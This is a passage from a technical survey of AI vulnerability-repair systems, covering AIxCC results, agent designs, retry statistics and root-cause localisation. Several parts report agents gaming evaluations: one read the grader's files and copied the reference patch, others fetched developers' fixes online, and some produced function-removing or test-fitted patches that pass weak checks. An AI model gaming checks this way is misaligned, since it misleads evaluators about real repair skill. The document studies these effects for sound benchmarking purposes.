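DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA gives the patch rate as 68%, which is the share of all 63; the systems patched 80% of the vulnerabilities they found.

The table shows how many vulnerabilities and patches each team received credit for, according to *PatchIsland*, and the final scores from Zhang, Park and colleagues. The counts include some bugs that the organisers had not planted.

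| Team | System | Vulnerabilities | Patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 43 | 31 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 34 | 20 | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 28 | 19 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 28 | 14 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 28 | 11 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 41 | 3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |

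The ranking is a poor measure of repair skill because breakdowns affected it so much. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission code. Buttercup and RoboDuck almost stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project, the network analyser Wireshark, produced about a terabyte of compiled files and filled their disks.

All seven systems ran some form of the basic loop, building their patches and replaying at least one reproducer. All but BugBuster also ran the project's tests. The systems differed in how they organised the models that wrote the patches.

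### Several agents under one coordinator

Atlantis runs several repair agents in parallel, using one coordinator and four workers, as *PatchIsland* describes. Each worker tries its agents one after another until one produces a patch. Agents that run at the same time use models from different companies, so one company's usage limits cannot stop them all. Atlantis accepts the first patch that passes the build, the replay and the tests.

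Team Atlanta wrote five of the agents itself, and made them deliberately different:

- MultiRetrieval gathers code related to the crash, then alternates between patching and further searches.
- Vincent works out what behaviour the project's code expects before it writes a patch.
- Martian gives crash analysis and patching to separate agents.
- ClaudeLike lets the patching agent call an analysis agent whenever it needs more context.
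- Prism cycles through analysis, patching and evaluation.

In the final, Atlantis also used ready-made coding agents such as Aider and SWE-agent.

Accepting the first valid patch favours fast agents over reliable ones. During development, the team noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early, which often passed when a project had few tests. It therefore ran the agents in a fixed order, with the more reliable ones first. In the team's tests, the top agent accounted for 91% of the successes.

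The coordinator then uses the patches to sort crashes, since a fuzzer often finds many inputs that trigger the same defect:

1. When a new crash arrives, the coordinator replays it on the versions of the program that earlier patches produced. If one of them no longer crashes, it treats the crash as a duplicate and starts no repair.
2. When a worker delivers a new patch, the coordinator replays the crashes that are still waiting and drops those that the patch stops.
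3. It also replays the inputs that belong to earlier patches. If the new patch stops all the inputs of an earlier one, it takes that patch's place.

Suppose the first patch for the table code allocates one more byte. The input `a"b"c` still crashes, so a worker looks for another patch. If the new patch counts the inner quotes, it stops both crashes and replaces the first. The central replay thus further checks the patches, provided the fuzzer has found a variant. But it favors any patch that stops more crashes. If the project's tests never quote a field, a patch that disables quoting would also replace the first, and the coordinator would then dismiss later crashes in that code as duplicates. *PatchIsland* acknowledges a related risk, that merging can produce one complicated patch for several unrelated bugs.

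Given reproducers for 92 vulnerabilities from the competition's data, the system produced plausible patches for 84. MultiRetrieval and Prism each matched that number alone when the team ran them five times on every bug, and the five agents together reached 87. Using different agents therefore added few patches beyond what repeated runs of one agent could achieve, but it helped more when an agent broke down. In the final, a code-navigation server that Martian relied on failed to start, and other agents supplied the patches. The coordinator had no backup, and three vulnerabilities went unpatched when a broken file link in systemd, a component of many Linux systems, stopped it from starting on that project.

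### Agents with separate roles

Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits, divides each repair among four agents. The first analyses the root cause, using several reproducers when it has them. The second chooses a strategy for the fix, and the third writes the patch. A reflection agent examines failures at each step and advises what to change. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-range models were enough if the workflow broke the problem into well-defined parts.

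RoboDuck, from Theori, leaves more to the model. An outer agent writes patches and calls an inner agent to answer questions about the source code. RoboDuck can also try to patch a suspected bug that has no reproducer, and therefore no crash to replay. To limit the risk, it holds such patches for at least 45 minutes and submits them only if its other patches have done well.

### Specialised systems and general coding agents

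General coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have no fixed procedure for security repair. Shen and colleagues compared several of them with the top three AIxCC systems on 213 C and C++ tasks in which the bug's cause was outside the crash stack. A task counted as solved only if the patch also stopped newly generated variants of the reproducer, passed the project's tests, and behaved the same as a reference repair on benign inputs.

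Every system in the table below used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Atlantis also used Claude Opus 4.8 and had a budget of $20 per task, compared with $5 for the others, so its result is not directly comparable. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent. The last column is the solved rate divided by the rate of stopped crashes.

| System | Original crash stopped | Task solved | Solved, as a share of crashes stopped |
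|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 97.2% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands | 98.1% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 53% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 59% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 64% |

Buttercup and RoboDuck did worse than Codex because they often failed to stop the crash. When they did stop it, their patches held up about as well as Codex's, although those crashes may have been the easier ones.

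Shen and colleagues trace most of these failures to the program around the model. In 23.5% of the tasks, Buttercup's search component found no relevant code and the system produced no patch. RoboDuck ends a run when it cannot apply a patch and has no earlier one, and it lets the model give up when its confidence is low. Several of Atlantis's agents follow fixed workflows that suited earlier models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. One of these agents, Martian, may change only one function per patch, and another, MultiRetrieval, regenerates all its changes from a fixed template on every attempt. Shen and colleagues argue that these rules made up for older models' weak planning but now waste the budget and keep stronger models from exploring the code.

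The older results are consistent with this. PatchAgent's most valuable mechanism corrected line numbers that GPT-4o got wrong, so it helps little when a model already writes well-formed patches. CodeRover-S also outperformed the more rigid Agentless.

However, the comparison also ran the AIxCC systems outside the setting their developers built them for. *PatchIsland* reports a similar experiment, in which its developers isolated the repair components of their two main rivals and ran them on the 92 vulnerabilities. Buttercup produced plausible patches for 57 and RoboDuck for 16, although RoboDuck had received credit for 19 patches in the final, where it also had to find the bugs itself. *PatchIsland* warns that isolating the components may have broken assumptions they depended on, and the same could be true of Shen and colleagues' test. Their test also did not include a specialised system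 designed around a 2026 model.

With the models of early 2025, specialised systems could still repair some vulnerabilities that other agents could not. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the 63 AIxCC vulnerabilities with their reproducers, and had experts check the patches. Claude Code repaired 33 correctly and MultiRetrieval 31. The competition systems had patched 43 vulnerabilities between them, including 16 that neither agent could repair. The two agents also repaired nine that no competition system had patched, mostly, it seems, because those systems had not found a reproducer, had run out of time or had broken down.

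Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The team ran ten combinations of four coding agents and five models on the same 63 crashes. Each combination had up to three attempts per crash, with error messages from failed attempts passed to the next, and the team reviewed all 630 final patches by hand. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 crashes and the weakest about 36. Even for the best combination, about a fifth of the accepted patches were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than 4.5, but changing the agent around the same model usually changed the total by only a few patches. GitHub's Copilot did better with Claude Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's own Claude Code did.

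Team Atlanta concludes that the choice of model matters more than the choice of framework (the program around the model). It ran each combination of model and framework only once, so differences of a few patches could be chance. All four frameworks were general coding agents, so the conclusion does not extend to specialised ones.

In Shen and colleagues' results, the solved rate with GPT-5.6 Sol varied by framework from 29.6% in RoboDuck to 59.2% in Codex. Changing the model inside OpenHands made almost as much difference, from 31.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gaps between general agents were smaller, with Codex and OpenHands one point apart on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code and OpenHands nine points apart on Claude Opus 4.8. The framework seems to matter most when it restricts what a capable model can do.

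### Repairs to real bugs

These systems have also repaired bugs that nobody planted. DARPA counted 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 11 patches for them in the AIxCC final, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 vulnerabilities and 12 patches. One of Atlantis's patches fixed an infinite recursion in pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, by recording which nodes the code had already visited. The library's maintainers merged a patch that differed from it by one blank line, though *PatchIsland* does not establish whether that patch came from Atlantis. Yu and colleagues tried PatchAgent on ten vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training cutoff, and eight of its patches passed the team's checks.

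The AIxCC finalists have released their systems as open source, but other developers cannot easily adopt them. In the final, the systems ran on clusters of cloud machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Zhang, Park and colleagues note that individual developers and small teams need something that runs cheaply on one machine. Team Atlanta has since published versions of the agents from its 2026 test on OSS-CRS, an open-source platform for such systems.

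## What the agent is told, and what repeated attempts do

The program around the model also controls what information the model starts with and how many attempts it gets. Better information and more attempts each produce patches that stop the crash more often, but many of the additional patches fail stricter checks.

### Build and test commands

Le and colleagues tested the effect of giving the agent the scripts that the grader would use to build each project and run its existing tests. They ran OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 on their 112 bugs twice, once with the scripts in the prompt and once without. Without them, the agent had to work out from the repository how to build and test each project. Both prompts described the bug, and the C and C++ descriptions included a sanitizer report, but neither prompt contained the reproducer.

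The grader then replayed the reproducer, ran the existing tests and finally ran the developer's test. The last check can catch bad patches that the first two miss. For example, the PHP interpreter crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because the function treated an array as a string. A patch that raises an error unless both arguments are strings stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a supported call whose output the developer's test checks.

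| Language (bugs) | Commands in the prompt | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developer's test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25) | no | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% |
| C/C++ (25) | yes | 92.0% | 88.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62) | no | 72.6% | 100.0% | 40.3% |
| Go (62) | yes | 69.4% | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| Rust (25) | no | 80.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Rust (25) | yes | 84.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% |

The commands made a clear difference only in C and C++. Nearly all Go and Rust projects build with the same standard commands, such as `go build` and `cargo build`, which a model can supply without being told. C and C++ projects use a variety of build systems and custom scripts, and an agent that can't build the project can't check its edits.

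With the commands, the number of stopped crashes in C and C++ rose from 18 to 23 out of 25, and the number of patches that passed the developer's test rose from 7 to 9. About 61% of the crash-stopping patches failed that test both with and without the commands.

These numbers are small and come from single runs, and each C or C++ bug accounts for four percentage points. If the commands changed the replay result for exactly five bugs, all for the better, chance could still explain it, since five changes would all go the same way one time in sixteen even if the commands made no difference. The two extra passes on the developer's test are even weaker evidence. Still, a difference this large makes published rates hard to compare when the prompts differ, and none of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed measures the effect.

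### The form of the reproducer

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues kept the build commands in the prompt and added the reproducer. For Go, the reproducer was the source code of a small program that triggers the bug, and for C and C++, it was a file path.

| Language (bugs) | Reproducer supplied | Crash stopped | Developer's test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (62) | no | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Go (62) | yes | 95.2% | 48.4% |
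| C/C++ (25) | no | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| C/C++ (25) | yes | 92.0% | 36.0% |

A Go reproducer shows the agent which function fails, with what arguments, and exactly what the grader will run. With it, the agent stopped 16 more crashes but passed only four more of the developers' tests. The share of bugs with a patch that stopped the crash but failed the developer's test rose from about 27% to 47%, and the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the test rose from 40% to 49%.

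The rise in stopped crashes is too large to plausibly be chance, because at least 16 Go bugs went from failure to success and at most three went the other way. The rise of four in developers' tests could be chance.

Le and colleagues say the reproducers had no effect in C and C++ because they were opaque binary files. Their own inventory only partly supports this, since it lists ten of the 25 reproducers as binary, ten as text, such as XML files and Vim scripts, and five as source code. There was also little room for improvement, because the agent had stopped 23 of the 25 crashes without a reproducer, and the sanitizer report already showed where the program failed. The experiment shows that a readable reproducer can help a great deal, but it doesn't establish whether a binary one helps.

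### Definitions and likely fault locations

An agent may have the bug's location and still lack the code it needs to write a patch. Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes an AIxCC semifinal bug in the web server Nginx. The team ran the coding agent Aider on it 20 times, and only five of the patches compiled. Two type definitions from the project's header files were missing from the model's context. When the team supplied them, 18 of 20 patches compiled. These figures don't show how many of the 18 patches were correct.

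In another of the team's examples, a missing definition also affects correctness. An invented feature for Nginx stores numbered options in a bitmap of two 64-bit words, which has room for 128 options. A faulty check allows numbers up to 1,023, so the program writes outside the bitmap. A constant in a header file limits valid numbers to those below 64. A model that sees only the bitmap could reasonably set the limit at 128, which would stop the overflow but still let the program accept 64 invalid numbers. Team Atlanta found that patches written without the constant consistently failed, because they either didn't compile or used the wrong logic.

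Wang and colleagues instead gave their agent, Kumushi, the source code of 20 functions likely to be involved in the fault. Kumushi selects these functions partly by generating variants of the reproducer and recording which functions run before each crash. On 178 C and C++ bugs, with GPT-5.2 as the model, Kumushi passed automatic checks on 85.4% of the bugs and Codex on 86.0%. The checks included 12 hours of fuzzing per bug.

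Graduate students in software security then compared the patches for the 144 bugs where both systems' patches had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which system wrote which. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and had no preference for the other 37. Information about the fault's location may improve patches in ways that those checks miss. But the list of functions may not be the only cause, because Kumushi's prompt also contained advice on writing good fixes, and Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

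### Answers left within reach

Some agents find the developers' own fix. Le and colleagues documented three cases with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- For a bug in xz, a Go compression library, the agent's first four actions after reading the description were web requests. The last one fetched the developers' fix.
- In bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages, the description mentioned an earlier, similar bug. The agent searched the project's version history and found a change that matched the needed fix.
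- For a PHP bug, the agent could read the grader's files, which included the developers' patch. Its edits were identical to that patch.

The first two patches passed both the replay and the developer's test. Searching a project's history is sensible, but a benchmark that allows it measures how well an agent can find an existing fix, and a newly discovered vulnerability doesn't have one. Even a strict check of the finished patch cannot detect copying, since a copied fix is usually correct. In their controlled experiments, Le and colleagues removed the version history, blocked internet access and hid the grader's files.

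### Larger budgets

Shen and colleagues tested whether more money would help by raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task for three agents. At every $5 step, they recorded how many of the 213 tasks each agent had solved. A task counted as solved only if it passed their stricter checks on variants and benign inputs.

| Agent and model | Solved at $5 | Best rate up to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% |
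| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Codex reached its best rate at $15 and gained nothing from the last $10. Raising the limit helped little because Codex had used up the $5 limit on only 6.6% of the tasks, or about 14, and had stopped by itself on most of the rest. It had also already stopped the original crash in nearly every task. A higher limit does little for a task where the agent stops by itself with a plausible but wrong patch. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the surrounding program rejected those patches and made the agent continue.

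Time limits can also distort results. Le and colleagues noticed that some runs took far longer than their commands should have needed. Claude Code was sending each shell command to a second model for a safety check, but their setup did not pass those requests on, so each command waited about 120 seconds before it ran. Under their usual 30-minute limit, 15 such commands would use up the entire run, and the result would look like a failure of the model.

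### The arithmetic of retries

As in the earlier calculation, let *c* be the chance that an attempt produces a correct patch and *w* the chance that it produces a wrong one that passes, with attempts independent and alike. An attempt fails the checks with probability *f* = 1 − *c* − *w*. The loop accepts a wrong patch on attempt *i* only if the first *i* − 1 attempts failed, which has probability *f*^(*i*−1) × *w*. Adding this up over *k* attempts gives

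    P(wrong patch accepted) = w + f·w + f²·w + ... + f^(k−1)·w
                            = w/(c + w) × (1 − f^k)

The same formula with *c* in place of the first *w* gives the chance of accepting a correct patch. As an illustration, with invented values of *c* = 0.3, *w* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.5:

| Attempts allowed | Correct patch accepted | Wrong patch accepted | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
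| 2 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 40.0% | 0.1% |

The share of accepted patches that are wrong stays at two in five, but the number of wrong patches grows along with the number of correct ones. The chance of ending with a correct patch cannot exceed *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is 60% here. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a stronger model's first attempt is correct more often than a weaker model's limit, the weaker model cannot catch up through repetition, however cheap its attempts are.

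Real bugs differ in difficulty, which makes retries look worse. Wang and colleagues ran PatchAgent ten times on each of 178 bugs, and it failed all ten times on 24 of them. If every run had a 50% chance of success on every bug, fewer than one such bug would be expected. A second illustration therefore mixes 1,000 easy bugs (*c* = 0.6, *w* = 0.1, *f* = 0.3) with 1,000 hard ones (*c* = 0.05, *w* = 0.35, *f* = 0.6):

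| Accepted on attempt | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 450 | 41% |
| 2 | 210 | 240 | 53% |
| 3 | 72 | 135 | 65% |
| All three | 932 | 825 | 47% |

Most easy bugs leave the loop after the first attempt, so later attempts are increasingly on hard bugs, where a passing patch is usually wrong. Passing patches from later attempts are therefore more likely to be wrong, even though the model gets no worse between attempts.

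Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They generated 200 solutions per exercise, accepted the first that passed the standard tests, and checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. Solutions accepted on later attempts were wrong more often. They then scored each correct solution as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, none of the four models gained from more than five attempts, even when there was no penalty for the attempts themselves.

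The mixed example gives a similar result. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the first attempt yields a net gain of 200 patches (650 − 450) but the second yields a net loss of 30 (210 − 240), so it is best to stop after one. If a wrong patch does half as much harm, a third attempt is still just worthwhile. The harm depends on what happens to the patch next. A wrong patch that a reviewer will reject takes some of the reviewer's time, while one that goes straight into a product can leave a vulnerability that everyone believes is fixed.

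### Attempts with feedback

Most loops return error messages after a failed attempt, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. These messages can raise *c*, since a compiler message or a new sanitizer report contains information about the program, but they can also raise *w*, since they describe the check that the next patch has to pass.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect on 449 reported issues in Python projects. For each issue, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test, both using the same model. The developers' own tests remained hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 patches went through a loop of up to 15 rounds, in which the model saw the test and its output and could revise either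 the patch or the test. Another 22 patches then passed, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the hidden tests rejected 33% of the first patches that had passed the generated test and 59% of those that passed after the loop.

Two things could explain the increase. The issues left for the loop were probably harder, as in the mixed example, or the model may have fitted its patches to the test it could see. To reduce the second effect, Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from Claude and reported only whether the patch had passed. The loop then gained 18 passing patches, of which 13 were wrong. When they also removed other hints, it gained 14, of which 8 were wrong. The share of wrong patches stayed high with the test hidden, which suggests that difficulty was the main cause, but the samples are too small to be sure.

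The original loop's eight correct patches amount to a net gain of five. One was for an issue that already had a correct patch, which had failed only because the generated test was faulty or too strict. The loop also turned two correct patches into wrong ones.

These percentages may not carry over to crash-driven repair. A generated test can specify the wrong behavior, whereas a reproducer triggers a real crash and the model can't rewrite it during repair. The direction of the effect should be the same wherever hard bugs remain after the first attempts. A loop can easily record the attempt on which each patch passed and apply stricter checks to patches from later attempts.

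## Fixes at the crash site and fixes at the root cause

A crash stack lists the functions that were still running when the program stopped. A function leaves the stack when it returns, but whatever it stored stays in memory. If it stored a wrong size or a stale pointer, a later function may fail because of it, and the report will name that function instead. In the comma-separated-table code, the mistake and the crash are one line apart in `quote_field`. They can be much further apart in an interpreter that translates a whole program before running it.

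### A compiler bug that crashes the virtual machine

mruby is a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. The two have to agree on how a method call passes its arguments. Up to 14 arguments go into separate slots called registers. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register.

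Shen and colleagues describe a bug in this arrangement, CVE-2022-1276. It is in `gen_assignment`, the compiler function that translates assignments such as `text[0, 3] = "abc"`. Ruby treats this as a method call whose arguments are the values in the brackets plus the assigned value. A keyword argument in the brackets takes up one more slot, so packing should start at 13 positional arguments when there is a keyword and 14 when there isn't. The function first computes the right threshold, but the later check that triggers the packing always uses 14.

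| In the brackets | Total with the assigned value | Compiler packs the arguments | Virtual machine looks for an array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 positional | 14 | no | no |
| 14 positional | 15 | yes | yes |
| 13 positional, 1 keyword | 15 | no | yes |

In the last row, the virtual machine's function `mrb_get_args` reads a count of 15 and treats the first register as a pointer to an array. But the register holds an ordinary argument, so the function reads from an invalid address and AddressSanitizer stops the program. The compiler has already finished by then, so `gen_assignment` is not on the stack.

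The developers corrected the packing check. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, places their change in `gen_assignment`. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, so that it unpacks the first register only if the register really holds an array. That stops the reported crash, but the compiler still produces the wrong bytecode, and the defect survives in two ways:

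- Other routines in the virtual machine also read arguments, and they have no such check. A similar assignment to part of an array still causes an invalid read.
- If the first argument happens to be an array, the new check passes. The virtual machine then takes that array's contents for the whole argument list, and the method silently works with the wrong arguments.

A reproducer variant could expose the unguarded routines. AddressSanitizer would not detect the wrong arguments, because reading a genuine array is a valid memory access.

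### Where agents edit

The mruby bug is one of 300 tasks in SEC-bench, where the only test is whether the original crash stops. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of them. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack. In the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was outside the stack, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the stack and passed the test.

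The stack is a sensible place to look, so the 81% figure is not alarming by itself. In an older study of Firefox crashes cited by Wang and colleagues, about 60% of fixes changed a function on the stack. The 64% figure is more informative. If both percentages refer to all the tasks in their groups, Codex edited the stack in about 88% of the tasks where the developers did so too. Where Codex edits therefore depends on where the bug is, but much less than it did for the developers.

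Part of that response may come from memorized fixes. Using a similarity score they built, Shen and colleagues found that 22% of Codex's patches on SEC-bench closely matched the developers' published fixes. They then moved old bugs into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. None of Codex's patches on these altered tasks counted as a close match. About 40% of the patches by three agents changed none of the places that the reference repair changed.

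The altered tasks form Shen and colleagues' benchmark, PatchBench, which includes only bugs whose fix is outside the call stack at the crash. To measure how far outside, they compare the set of functions on the stack when the program first reaches the place that the developers fixed (*F*) with the set on the stack at the crash (*C*).

    overlap = (functions in both F and C) / (functions in F or C)

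In the table code, *F* is `quoted_size`, `quote_field` and the harness, and *C* is `write_quoted`, `quote_field` and the harness. They share two of the four functions, so the overlap is 0.5, the highest value PatchBench allows.

Off-stack bugs are harder for specialised systems as well. *Prism* (2026) reports that its system, which has separate teams of agents for analysis, patching and evaluation, fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from AIxCC. The system fixed 13 of the 21 whose fix location was missing from the stack trace (62%), and therefore 64 of the other 71 (90%). The comparison systems fixed between 0% and 38% of those 21.

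### Carrying the crash condition backwards

ExtractFix, a system from before the current agents, treats the search for an earlier fix location as a problem in logic. Gao and colleagues turn a single crash into a crash-free constraint, a condition that must hold at the crash site for every input. They then work out what it requires at an earlier point and change the code there. Their main example comes from Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools. Rewritten here with a `while` loop, the code fills a buffer `r` of `size` bytes by repeatedly copying the part already filled:

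```c
1  done = 3;                       /* bytes filled so far */
2  while (done < size / 2) {
3      memcpy(r + done, r, done);
4      done *= 2;
5  }
6  if (done < size)
7      memcpy(r + done, r, size - done);
```

The C function `memcpy` requires that the source and destination do not overlap. If `size` is 13, the loop stops at `done` = 6, because 13/2 rounds down to 6. Line 7 then copies seven bytes from `r` to `r + 6`, so the last source byte is also the first destination byte. ExtractFix repairs this in four steps:

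1. It fills in a template for the type of error. For `memcpy(p, q, s)` the template is *p + s ≤ q* or *q + s ≤ p*. For line 7 this reduces to *size ≤ 2 × done*, which is false for 13 and 6.
2. It looks for places to make the change. A candidate must influence the values in the constraint, and every path to the crash must pass through it. The loop condition on line 2 meets both requirements.
3. It carries the constraint back to that place by symbolic execution, which runs the code with symbols instead of particular numbers. The new loop condition *f* has to satisfy this rule:

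        if f(done, size) is false and done < size, then size ≤ 2 × done

4. It proposes conditions and asks a solver for values that break the rule. The original condition fails for `done` = 6 and `size` = 13, so the next proposal has to handle that case. The search ends at `done <= size / 2`, which is equivalent to the developers' fix.

Fix2Fit, the fuzzing-based system from 2019, produced the equivalent of `done < size / 2 || done == 6` for the same bug. With that condition, the program works for a size of 13 but still crashes for a size of 7.

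According to the ExtractFix project page, its patches are guaranteed to prevent the original crash on all inputs. This is a far stronger check than replaying the reproducer, but it covers only that crash. A loop condition that is always true would also satisfy the rule, because the program would never reach line 7. ExtractFix therefore favors patches that stay close to the original code. The guarantee also depends on the symbolic execution, which follows loops for only a limited number of iterations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to incorrect patches. Their templates cover failed assertions, out-of-bounds accesses, integer overflows, overlapping copies, null pointers and division by zero, but not use after free.

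Symbolic execution is also hard to apply to large programs. Wang and colleagues tested LoopRepair, a newer system that combines a language model with KLEE, the symbolic execution tool that ExtractFix also uses. KLEE compiled for only 68 of their 178 bugs and gave usable output for five. LoopRepair produced plausible patches for four.

### Ranking the functions that ran

Wang and colleagues designed Kumushi after examining the 24 bugs that PatchAgent never repaired, treating the place the developers patched as the right location. PatchAgent never found or examined that location for nine of the bugs. Finding the right function would have solved only part of the problem, because PatchAgent did examine the right line for the other 15. For nine of those, it then edited somewhere else. For the other six, it stayed at the right line but could not write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash.

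Kumushi builds its list of 20 likely functions in four steps:

1. A fuzzer mutates the reproducer for up to 12 hours and keeps only inputs that still crash. Kumushi replays them, logs every function that runs on the way to each crash, and adds the functions on the original crash stack.
2. A static analysis, which examines the source without running it, adds functions that use the same variables as the crashing line and functions that are close to the crash stack in the program's network of calls.
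3. Kumushi scores each function by the evidence against it, after removing harnesses and standard library functions.
4. It spreads the lower part of the ranking across different source files, keeps the top 20, and puts their code in the model's first prompt.

Each kind of evidence has a weight that depends on the type of crash. Some kinds tend to repeat each other, such as the call stacks from when a block was allocated and when it was freed, so Kumushi groups them into families. Within a family, the largest weight *w₁* counts in full and the others are discounted, up to a cap *c*. The total then combines the family scores *s₁*, *s₂* and so on. With the discount from the paper's example, the formulas are:

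    family score = min(c, w₁ + 0.25 × (w₂ + w₃ + ...))
    total score  = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × ...

Suppose that, for a use after free, the function `do_close` appears on the crash stack (weight 0.85), the free stack (0.90) and the allocation stack (0.65). The two memory-related weights give 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 1.06, which the cap reduces to 0.95. Combining this with the crash-stack weight gives 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. A function that appears only on the crash stack scores 0.85, and one that appears only in the memory records scores at most 0.95. The formula therefore favours functions supported by independent kinds of evidence.

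The human reviewers compared Kumushi's patches with Codex's and also judged whether each plausible patch fixed the root cause. By a majority vote of three reviewers, 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (84.9%) and 119 of Codex's 153 (77.8%) did. This difference is not statistically significant, although the reviewers' preference for Kumushi in direct comparisons was. The root-cause judgement is also uncertain, since any two reviewers disagreed on about 14% of Kumushi's patches and 19% of Codex's.

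A bug in the audio library libsndfile shows how the list can help. The library decodes compressed sound in blocks, and its loop assumes that each block's data is a multiple of 4 bytes per channel. A malformed file can declare a block size that breaks this assumption, and the loop then writes past its buffer. The function that reads the file's header came first in Kumushi's ranking, above the function that crashed. The model added the missing check there, so the patched library rejects such files. Codex worked out the same condition while reading the code, but after looking through several related functions, it left the condition out and added bounds checks inside the loop.

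The ranking fails on another mruby bug. While compiling the expression `~(:regex or 1*1)`, mruby replaces a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it has set the destination of a jump. The jump then lands in the middle of an instruction, so the virtual machine misreads the bytecode and runs past the end of a table. Static analysis cannot follow the error through the bytecode, and the compiler's functions run so routinely that the traces do not single out the faulty one. Kumushi's patch only added a check on the table index in the virtual machine. Codex wrote a small tool to print the bytecode, found the one-byte shift, and repaired the compiler. A ranking prepared in advance can help a model start in the right place, but a capable agent sometimes needs evidence that was not collected beforehand.

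### Comparing a crashing run with a safe one

A crash report describes a single failed run, in which many variables have unusual-looking values. *ContraFix* tries to find the one that matters by comparing that run with a nearly identical run that succeeds. One agent edits the reproducer to make variants, aiming for at least one that causes the same type of error and one that finishes normally. A second agent inserts print statements around the failure and runs both kinds of input. It discards variables that stay the same and writes a short specification based on those that consistently differ. A third agent turns the specification into a patch.

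The paper's example is also from mruby, a heap overflow (CVE-2018-12248). Four variables could explain the crash, but only the argument count differs between the runs. The program runs safely with 62 arguments and crashes with 63. The resulting specification requires the patching agent to enlarge the virtual machine's stack so that it has at least two more slots than there are arguments, before any code uses them.

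For the table code, a good pair would be `a"b` and `axb`. The program requests six bytes for each field, but writes seven for the first and six for the second. The only relevant difference is the quote mark, which suggests that the size calculation ignores quotes. However, a model could also conclude from the same evidence that `write_quoted` should stop after six bytes, because the comparison shows what causes the crash but not where the program should handle it.

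The system also stores successful repairs and successful ways of making variants, and retrieves them for later tasks. Its developers tested the parts separately on 200 SEC-bench tasks with GPT-5-mini:

| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Patching agent alone | 48.0% |
| Adds paired runs and their analysis | 75.0% |
| Adds analysis of the crashing run only, and stored repairs | 74.0% |
| Adds paired runs, their analysis and stored repairs | 79.0% |
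| Full system | 84.0% |

The paper attributes the 27-point rise from 48.0% to 75.0% to the paired comparison, but this step also introduces the analysing agent and its print statements. The configurations that scored 74.0% and 79.0% differ only in whether the system makes variants, and in that comparison the safe runs add five points, or ten tasks.

The variants seem to matter for some bugs. The full system obtained a good pair for 175 of the 200 tasks, and it failed at least 20 of the other 25. Those bugs may also have been harder for other reasons, such as complicated file formats.

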